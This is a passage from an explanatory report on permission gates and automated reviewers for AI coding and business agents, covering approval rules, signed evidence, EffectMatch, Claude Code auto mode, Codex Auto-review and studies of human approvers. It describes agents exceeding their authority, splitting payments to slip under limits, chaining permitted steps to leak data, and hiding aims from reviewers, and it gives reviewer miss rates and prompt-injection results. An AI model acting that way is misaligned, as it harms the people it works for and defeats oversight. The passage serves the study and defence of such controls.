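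*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls steps 2 to 4 an "approval gate". Huang and Zhou present it as a compromise between prompting people so often that they approve by reflex and prompting them so rarely that irreversible damage gets through. They suggest sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much harm a mistake would do. Sorting too coarsely blocks safe actions, while sorting too finely makes the rules hard to maintain.

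The order in which a system checks its rules can change the result. Claude Code checks rules that forbid an action first, then rules that require approval, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match. Docker's *Permissions* page says its agent software applies rules that allow an action before rules that require approval. Suppose the manager allows all payments to suppliers on file but wants to be asked about payments over £500. A £700 payment to a supplier on file matches both rules. The manager gets a prompt under Claude Code's order, but under Docker's the payment goes through without one.

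Developers can also add their own checking programs to Claude Code, which run before these rules apply. Such a program can refuse a call, but according to Anthropic, its approval doesn't bypass rules that forbid the call or require the user's confirmation. A mistake in the program can therefore block calls that should run, but it can't allow a forbidden one.

The gate can fail. In AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, the gate refuses an action after any timeout, missing rule or internal error. This prevents unchecked actions, but a broken gate also stops urgent protective ones, such as blocking a stolen card. A firm that relies on an agent for such protective actions needs another way to carry them out.

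A permission can also come with a duty. In one of AgenticRei's example policies, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only if it presents an approval signed by a treasury authority named in the policy. If the payment is large enough, the agent must report it to the US financial regulator within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt. The gate can record the duty and raise an alarm when the deadline passes, but it can't ensure that the agent files the report.

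### One decision or three

Faramesh and AgentBound both put a gate between the agent and its tools, but they organise the decision differently. Faramesh makes a single decision from the action, the current policy and the state of the system, such as how much the agent has spent today. It permits the action, refuses it, or defers it until something changes, such as a person approving it. The same inputs always produce the same decision, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

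When a person approves an action in Faramesh, the software adds the approval to the state of the system and decides again whether the action may run. Suppose an agent requests a payment to a supplier at noon, the firm bans payments to that supplier at three, and a manager who hasn't heard about the ban approves the payment at four. The software uses the new policy for the second decision and refuses the payment.

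AgentBound, described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, combines three separate judgements. The first is whether the action falls within the authority delegated to the agent. The second comes from the owner's signed rules about how the agent should behave, which can cover, for example, when to ask for approval. The third comes from the website or service that will carry out the action, which publishes a description of what the action does, how risky it is and whether it can be reversed.

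AgentBound applies the strictest of the three judgements. If any of them is a refusal, AgentBound refuses the action. If none is a refusal but at least one calls for review, the action waits for review. The conditions and duties from all three apply.

Suppose a timber supplier whose bills usually come to £300 sends one for £900. The delegation permits the payment because it is within the agent's £1,000 limit. But the owner's rules require review of any bill at three times the usual amount, so the payment waits for the manager, who can approve it. If the bill were for £1,400, her approval wouldn't be enough, because in AgentBound a review can't extend the delegation. She would have to raise the limit itself, which is a more deliberate act than clicking "approve". In Faramesh, whether an approval can lift a limit depends on the policy.

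Combining judgements conservatively also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent judgements stopped 2 per cent of harmless actions, together they would stop about 6 per cent. A service that customers will blame for accidents has little reason to describe its own actions leniently, so the owner may end up reviewing harmless actions.

The evidence for the two systems is uneven. Fatmi tested several ways to bypass Faramesh on one computer. All 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to use an old authorisation for a new action. When 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran a second time. Faramesh identifies copies by their standard form, so if the firm really owes a supplier £200 twice, the two requests need different invoice numbers or a rule that allows repeats.

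Fatmi also reports that, in normal operation, 99.93 per cent of attempts complied with the rule that nothing executes without a valid authorisation. By the paper's definition, the other 0.07 per cent did execute without one. Fatmi attributes these to deliberately malformed requests and faults introduced by the test software, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the bypass tests, in which no attempt succeeded.

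AgentBound has no results yet. Its developers have designed a benchmark to measure how often the gate decides correctly and how many violations it lets through. They have also designed signed receipts that identify the exact version of each set of rules used in a decision. An outsider could use a receipt to rerun the decision and check whether the gate applied its rules correctly, but not whether the rules were sensible.

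### Evidence for a software deployment

Some rules depend on facts that a tool call doesn't contain. A request to release new software to customers looks the same whether or not the software passed its tests. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes that the agent collect signed evidence of such facts from independent sources. The agent can carry the evidence but can't forge it, and it has no power to release the software itself.

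The agent first declares that it intends to deploy. A program called the hub replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the evidence the hub requires. The agent then contacts three separate systems, which run the automated tests, manage code review and scan for security flaws. Each digitally signs and returns a message containing its findings, its name, the identifier and an expiry time.

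When the agent submits the messages, the hub checks every signature, confirms that each message has the right identifier, rejects anything out of date and makes sure nothing is missing. It applies a fixed policy to the findings only after these checks. If the findings satisfy the policy, the hub deploys the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and it records the decision with the evidence.

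The table applies the paper's policy to two imaginary requests. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests exercise.

| Finding | Policy | Monday's request | Tuesday's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Coverage | At least 80% | 94.2% | 91% |
| Approvals from reviewers | At least 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unresolved review comments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical security flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
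| High-severity security flaws | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | | Deploy | Refuse |

On Tuesday the agent might submit Monday's clean security scan instead of the new one. The hub would reject it, because the scan carries Monday's identifier and has expired. If the agent changed the identifier or the expiry time, the signature would no longer match.

This arrangement applies another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock is safer with two keys than with one if different people hold them. Here, someone who fools the agent would still have to corrupt whichever source holds the damaging fact. But a signature shows only who signed a message, so if someone breaks into the scanning system, the hub will accept its false reports.

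The paper's sample message from the testing system also has no field for the code version, which a real system would need. Without it, an agent could change the code after the tests and release the new version with genuine, current evidence about the old one.

Collecting this evidence takes time and engineering effort, which is reasonable for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones, according to the paper. The furniture maker might require separate messages from a supplier and the bank before changing the supplier's bank details, but no such evidence before paying for varnish.

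### How approval and execution come apart

Security researchers call a stale approval a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers devoted to it. One found it in ten open-source agents that use web browsers, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

The other, *Mind the Gap* (2025), includes a countermeasure in which a model rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it. "Check whether the room is free, then book it" might become an instruction to confirm that the room is free immediately before booking. This adds little overhead, but it is still only an instruction, which the agent may not follow.

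An expiry time on approvals reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the firm has a one in 100,000 chance of blocking a particular supplier in any given hour, and the agent makes 1,000 payments a month. If each payment waits 16 hours overnight after approval, about two a year will go to a supplier that the firm has just blocked. If approvals expire after five minutes, that will happen about once a century, but the manager would have to approve each payment no more than five minutes before it runs, which defeats the purpose of an overnight run. Checking the supplier's status again just before each payment is easier and lets her approve payments in advance.

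An approved action can also run more times than the person intended. Suppose the agent sends an approved payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent sees an error and tries again, paying the supplier twice on one approval.

Finally, an action may have an effect that the request doesn't show. In another version of the invoice 4711 example from Zhang and colleagues, the database contains a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when certain data changes. When the agent marks the invoice as paid, the trigger also creates a notification. The manager approved a correct request and the database reported success, but the system now holds a notification record that nobody approved.

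### The Effect Commit Contract

Zhang and colleagues propose the Effect Commit Contract to close all three gaps. The application approves a result instead of only a request, and the software makes a change permanent only if the actual result matches the approved one. For invoice 4711, the application specifies beforehand that the status should change from "pending" to "paid" and that everything else under comparison should stay the same. The agent can't write this specification, because it would then be checking its own work.

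The EffectMatch software first rejects any stale approval and marks a current one as used. The approval stays used even if the computer then crashes, so a restart can't repeat the payment. If the firm blocks a supplier after the approval, EffectMatch can catch this only if the supplier's status is part of the information it compares. It would miss a block listed only in a separate system that nobody has connected.

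EffectMatch next checks every route by which the action could leave a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it stops the process if it finds a route of an unknown kind. It then runs the action inside a database transaction, which lets it inspect the changes while it can still cancel them.

The comparison with the approved result can end in three ways:

- **Exact.** The changes match. EffectMatch checks once more that nothing has moved, then makes them permanent.
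- **Diverged.** Something is missing, extra or different. With invoice 4711, the extra notification appears at this point, so EffectMatch cancels both changes and the invoice stays "pending".
- **Indeterminate.** EffectMatch can't establish everything that happened, as when a bank's reply gets lost.

EffectMatch saves the outcome, and later tasks that depend on the action may start only if that outcome was exact. If the bank's reply is lost, the agent can't retry the payment or tell the accounts system that the supplier has been paid until someone finds out what happened.

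#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues ran business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, with and without deliberate faults. They compared EffectMatch with executing the actions directly and with a common safeguard that discards the work whenever a tool reports an error.

| Test | Direct execution | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 tasks without faults: correct results saved, of 618 runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
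| Same tasks with a missing change: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Same tasks with a repeated change: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| 12 tasks with four kinds of fault: wrong results saved | 117 | 117 | 0 |

Discarding work whenever the agent hits an error is a poor way to filter out wrong results. It threw out 21 correct results in which the agent had recovered from an error, and it missed every wrong result that produced no error.

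Another test shows why a better reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. It used 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one action in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, let both actions through in 8 pairs and held both back in 30, so it judged 8 harmless actions and 30 harmful ones correctly. No reviewer with the same information could do better overall, because approving a harmless action means also approving the harmful one that looks identical. Comparing the results afterwards, while the changes were still reversible, correctly identified the harmful action in all 38 pairs.

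The perfect scores depend on knowing the right answer in advance. For the 206 tasks, the researchers used saved results from earlier correct runs, which a firm wouldn't have for a new invoice. They worked out the approved results independently for the other 12 tasks and for three database tasks. The tests therefore show that the comparison works, but not how often an ordinary business could specify the right result. That is easy for marking an invoice as paid but much harder for reorganising a customer database.

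EffectMatch added about a thousandth of a second to a typical business task, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, but its caution can hold up work even when the result is correct. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded the outcome, and EffectMatch held back the follow-up work every time.

The method is also weaker outside the firm's own systems. A database can hold a change for inspection, but most banks won't make a trial payment. For some outside services, EffectMatch can build the request from the approved result and attach a code that makes the service ignore repeated requests. For the rest, it can only constrain the request and examine any available evidence afterwards. If a payment is wrong, EffectMatch stops the next step, but the money has already been sent. A refund would be a new action that needs its own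 approval.

### What a correct gate misses

A gate can work as designed and still fail to stop a harmful action. The hub in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* controls only the actions an organisation has designated as high-risk. If the organisation designates software deployment but not changes to settings, an agent could switch on an unfinished feature from an earlier deployment by changing a setting, and the hub would never receive a request.

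Refusing everything that no rule covers would close this gap, but it would also mean stopping many harmless actions or asking about them. Joshi and colleagues reduce the work by writing rules for categories. A rule against reading protected health information also covers genetic test results, as long as someone has recorded that they belong to that category. A new kind of record may get no protection until someone does the same for it.

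The policy can also be wrong. In the deployment example, test coverage of 80 per cent satisfies the rule even if the untested 20 per cent is the code that charges customers' cards. Every signature would be valid and the log would be complete. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* leaves the organisation responsible for getting the policy right.

An agent that reaches a harmful goal through permitted steps is harder to deal with. If each payment is limited to £1,000, an agent could still send one supplier £4,800 in five payments of £960. A rule about running totals would catch this, and Faramesh supports such rules because its decisions can take past spending into account. Huang and Zhou recommend adding outer limits, such as restrictions on network access, caps on the number of requests and a fixed budget, for actions that are safe alone but dangerous together.

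Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds. An agent might read the customer list, which it needs for invoicing, save a summary of it, and then email the summary to an address it is allowed to write to. Each step passes the check, but together they disclose the customer list. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* compares this to a doctor who meets every formal requirement for a prescription but writes it for an illegitimate purpose. It recommends human review of new or unusual patterns. To do that, the reviewer has to see the earlier steps as well as the one awaiting approval.

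## Whether a person or an automated reviewer should decide

Fixed rules can settle most requests at a gate, but a person or a model has to decide the rest. Until recently the user decided, by clicking "approve" or "deny" on a prompt. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let users of their coding agents hand these decisions to a model that acts as an automated reviewer.

This was partly because many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that a computer runs directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning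 with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

Both companies also worry that people approve prompts out of habit, because Claude Code users accept nearly all of them. That rate is weak evidence of habit, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which presumably doesn't get bored, also approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to test them with requests they ought to refuse.

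### How the reviewer in Claude Code works

Claude Code's automated review is called "auto mode", and many actions skip it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files without review, and can do anything the user's own narrow rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo those edits later. The reviewer handles everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the reviewer.

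The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. An agent might persuade the reviewer that the user had already agreed to something, and attackers plant instructions in tool results. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When it provided only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the least overreach but refused things users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen arrangement, if the agent asks to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

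Review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards refusal, and the model then reasons at more length about any action the check flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick check alone stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real overreach, measured on 52 cases. The two stages together stopped 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of the overreach. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for fewer mistaken refusals.

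More than twenty default rules describe what the reviewer should block, including irreversible deletion, switching off logs and releasing software to customers. Under its instructions, the reviewer treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the reviewer stopped the agent when it requested a role with full administrative control.

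A user's explicit request can override many of these rules, but not the ones Anthropic calls hard denies. For example, the company designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

Each refusal message includes the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and returns to asking the user. If the agent is running in a script with no user to ask, the software ends the run.

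### How Codex differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders and run commands but can't use the internet by default. Its automated reviewer, Auto-review, handles only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals, which left three requests for a person.

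OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation gives the rules for refusals and overrides in the table below.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, and actions under narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox and existing rules already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results; it can also look things up |
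| When repeated refusals stop the agent | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or ten of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| How a user can override a refusal | By authorising the action explicitly; for a hard deny, by leaving auto mode or running the command personally | By approving that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse |

The Codex reviewer can find out who owns a file before the agent deletes it, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested version 0.164.0, in which the reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and gave each action one rating for how well the user's request authorised it and another for its risk.

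Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to catch an agent that hides its aims. Such an agent could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reaches the reviewer.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that included a request people ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

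The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode refused 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Reviewer refused | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If each command had needed approval from both the reviewer and the tester, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the reviewer missed, a lower rate than for the other commands. People who receive three requests instead of 720 might read them more carefully, but this experiment didn't test that.

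Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect habit, but it may also reflect differences between testers, because each faced one dangerous command and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Habit also can't be the main reason people did so badly, because even the early group missed five commands out of six.

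Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want this result. The test also suited the automated reviewer, because a "clearly dangerous command" is what its rules describe. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose, so some may have reasonably assumed that damage there didn't matter. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands were caught, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. In Anthropic's earlier tests, however, its reviewer stopped only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, which suggests that it is far from refusing everything.

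These weaknesses are serious, but the gap is very large. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 54 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, accepted that the reviewer works better than constant prompting. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the commands got past it, asked for more independent confirmation, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

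### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

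This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic recommends the same caution for high-stakes changes. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work where mistakes are serious, and will look worse even if manual approval is safer.

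The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 24 in each mode. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total in auto mode and 381 in manual mode, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4 per cent in auto mode and 6.3 per cent in manual mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

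Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. Apollo tested the reviewer again, partly on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On that hidden set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement on the hidden set matters most because it is hard to explain as a patch for known examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so 7 per cent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

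Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode. The models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, so the test could show little about how much the reviewer helped. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut successful attacks from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI has since updated it.

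### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Attacks and obviously destructive commands are bad whoever asks for them. Other actions are wrong only when they conflict with what the principal meant. Deleting a folder of old test results is fine if it's yours and overreach if it belongs to a colleague, even though the command can look the same.

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark around such cases. Its 128 requests ask an agent to clean up branches (separate lines of work on the same code), cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files. Each request has a clear goal but may not specify which items it covers. The researchers tested Claude Code's auto mode with the model Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, according to Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

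Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, partly because edits to project files skip the reviewer. These edits made up 36.8 per cent of all the actions that changed something. Agents often edited a file directly when the usual program for a task was missing. Even among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and refused 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

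The reviewer did worst on the actions that looked least alarming. Machine Heart reports that it missed 94.4 per cent of the overreach when a request concerned a single item, compared with 77.6 per cent when the request covered everything under a ticket. This suggests it was judging how dangerous an action looked more than whether anyone had authorised it.

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues ran the same requests on newer versions of three coding agents. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code 2.1.311 (54 per cent), 78 of 84 in Codex (93 per cent) and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code (80 per cent). These figures cover only actions that reached a reviewer, so Claude Code's 54 per cent is comparable with the earlier figure of 70.3 per cent, not 81.0 per cent. Codex's reviewer refused 10 per cent of authorised actions and 7 per cent of unauthorised ones, so its refusals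 on these requests did not help distinguish unauthorised actions from authorised ones.

The samples are small, and a model's decisions vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues retested Claude Code's reviewer on the same 24 actions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

The cause was that for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool result contained the rule that the action broke. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files under certain tickets, but the benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only that user's own files, which no reviewer could have known. Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating whose items the agent could change, in which environment and for which project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

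| Agent | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Authorised actions refused, original request | Authorised actions refused, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for the lack of that sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach with a stronger reviewer. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software counts as refusing the action. In a different set of tasks, the same model blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

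The agents improved too. When they redid all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This is a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and a real user would sometimes leave something out. Agents may not ask about the omission. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents vague instructions with no approval prompts. The agents touched the wrong thing or did too much in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted.

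AmPermBench is therefore consistent with Anthropic's experiment. The reviewer is good at recognising dangerous commands but poor at inferring what a user left unsaid. A user might do better on AmPermBench because they know whose files the request was about, but nobody has tested this. The prompt would also have to show the owner's name, because with only a job number the user couldn't identify the owner any better than the model can.

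### Why people caught more in a smaller study

In Yan's study, people who had to approve or reject every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants had no software background, while Anthropic's testers were professionals.

Fatigue explains little of the difference, because the testers caught only 17 per cent even early on. A more likely reason is that Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient, data or amount involved, so that "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" needed no interpretation. Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do, and even an attentive person can fail to recognise a destructive one.

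Overreach was also far more common in Yan's study, at seven of 18 actions. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command in a session that could run to dozens of prompts, and a person who has approved 40 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. But people don't seem to keep blocking a larger share of overreach as it becomes more common. In Yan's automated-reviewer group, overreach made up seven of the ten prompts people saw, but they blocked 54 per cent of it, no more than the people who saw every action.

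Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, which may have made them more inclined to refuse than a developer in the middle of a project. The two percentages also measure different skills, since declining travel insurance takes an opinion about what the user asked for, whereas catching a dangerous command takes technical knowledge. Yan's study therefore can't show that people would be better than an automated reviewer at spotting dangerous commands.

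It suggests that better prompts could help. Filtering out routine requests is not enough, since people in the automated-reviewer group still approved nearly half of the overreach.

### Pilots and consent

Aviation researchers had found the same weakness in people with much more training. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation needed the pilots' consent before it acted. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

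The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction. A developer faces a similar difficulty when an agent has the right goal but proposes a command with a damaging side effect. The developer can easily approve the goal, but has to work through what the command will do to find the fault.

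Most of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* nonetheless strongly preferred automation that waits for consent, mainly because it gave them control. When time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless stopped. The shift when time was short is sensible, since consent broke down under time pressure in the flights. However, feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission designs, including the one that let the most overreach through.

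### Whether authority still comes first

Suppose the furniture maker's finance manager writes that the agent may archive any supplier the firm hasn't used for two years, and a model checks each request against that sentence. The model may misread a date, as a clerk might, but it is applying a decision she has already made. If she writes only "tidy up the supplier records" and the agent submits a request to delete a colleague's entries, her instruction doesn't settle whether it may, and the model can only guess what she would want.

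Wang and colleagues argue that intent can come only from a person, so a model can only infer it, and even a better model can't supply information that nobody gave. Yang and colleagues' results fit this, since one sentence from the user did what stronger models couldn't. Wang and colleagues also argued from industry practice, finding in April 2026 that none of 21 deployed systems relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That evidence is now out of date, since according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan, although fixed rules still run before the reviewer does.

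One could argue that a manager who turns on auto mode has authorised the reviewer's guesses in advance by letting the agent do whatever the reviewer approves. This argument works if she chose the arrangement and has some idea of what the reviewer lets through, but it works less well for a user who never chose it. Anthropic wrote the default rules and switched new sessions to auto mode on 14 August for users on several plans who hadn't set a default. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed Auto-review's defaults for models with strong hacking abilities in a software update on 5 August. In these cases, the person who decided before the agent acted worked for the developer.

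The reviewers also make mistakes about authority. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent when it didn't cover the action. A request to tidy a set of proposed code changes, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Codex's reviewer sometimes approves actions that it has itself rated as poorly authorised. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, it gave that rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It refused all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A principal who wants authority to come first needs a reviewer that refuses or asks whenever authority is missing, however small the risk.

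Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already divide the work this way. Engineers at Nuro, a car-automation company, forbid the most dangerous commands and let the reviewer judge the rest. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand explained that "you're still responsible for what happens".

The furniture maker could do the same. The gate already has its payment limits, so the manager would mainly need to tell the reviewer in writing which records the agent may change. The reviewer should also ask her when nothing she has said provides a basis for an action. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often such questions would interrupt people. But OpenAI's illustration had only three stops in 10,000 actions, so a reviewer could ask many more questions before users faced hundreds of prompts again.

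## Acting first, then reviewing and undoing

A principal can avoid most of these prompts through after-the-fact review, which means letting the agent act and inspecting the result later. This protects the principal only if someone notices a bad result in time and can do something about it, so its advocates usually combine it with ways of undoing actions. Most of those methods come from databases.

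### From databases to permissions

Suppose two clerks edit the same supplier's record at once, and one overwrites the other's change. Databases traditionally prevented this with locks, which made the second clerk wait for the first. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) argued that most of this waiting is unnecessary. If two programs each pick one of 1,000 records at random, they need a lock only about one time in 1,000.

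Kung and Robinson proposed letting both programs go ahead. Each program first reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The database then checks whether another program has changed anything the first one relied on. If not, the database makes the copies public. Otherwise, it discards them and the program starts again. Kung and Robinson called this optimistic because it is efficient only if conflicts are rare. But the check comes before anyone else can see the changes, so a failed check only wastes some work. Even the answer to a query has to pass the check before the database returns it.

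Some jobs take hours or days, and holding back their changes for that long would delay everyone else. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions that take effect one at a time. Each has a compensating action, meant to cancel its effect later if necessary. For example, if the system fails after booking three of a customer's five flights, it cancels those three bookings. It does this by subtracting one from each flight's current number of reservations, because restoring the number recorded at the start would erase bookings other customers have made since. Unlike Kung and Robinson's method, a saga lets other people see and use unfinished work.

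Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, applied the idea to permissions. An employee with a deadline finds that someone has changed the printer settings, and can't reach the administrator. An ordinary access system would stop the employee from fixing them. Povey's would allow the fix, log it and let the administrator reverse it later if it was unreasonable. The approach applies only to "questionable" actions, which fall between those the rules plainly allow and those they forbid as dangerous.

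In Povey's system, an action can run only if someone has certified a compensating action for it and an administrator has authorised the user to perform it. People therefore still grant authority in advance, through a standing rule about reversible actions. Povey also assumed that users mostly behave well and that administrators can punish those who don't, but punishment deters an agent less than an employee. He recommended the method for urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but not for accounting or finance, where he thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit. His view of finance counts against letting an agent pay invoices before anyone reviews them.

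### Judging results instead of proposals

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *GoEx*. They argued that people find it hard to tell what code will do by reading it, but much easier to judge the result once it has run. They therefore proposed "post-facto validation", in which the agent acts and a person then evaluates the outcome. Their software for running agents' actions, also called GoEx, was meant to make this safe enough through undo and damage confinement.

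Undoing an action sometimes requires preparation. If an email service can't recover deleted messages, the software can save a copy of a message before deleting it. Keeping a copy of everything takes a lot of storage, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping related actions and saving the state of the system between groups. A user can also ask for the system to return to its starting state if any step of a task fails.

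Damage confinement covers actions that nobody can undo. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to their bank account. These limits have to be in place before the agent acts, so even this argument for acting first relies on some decisions made in advance.

The claim that results are easier to judge seems right for many tasks. A manager can see that a chart shows the wrong months without reading the code that drew it. The claim is less convincing when the harm is something missing or hidden, such as a deleted file that nobody will need until taxes are due. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive late, by which time the system may have built further work on a mistake. Their example of undoing an action, deleting a sent Slack message, works fully only if nobody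 has read the message.

### Restoring a saved state

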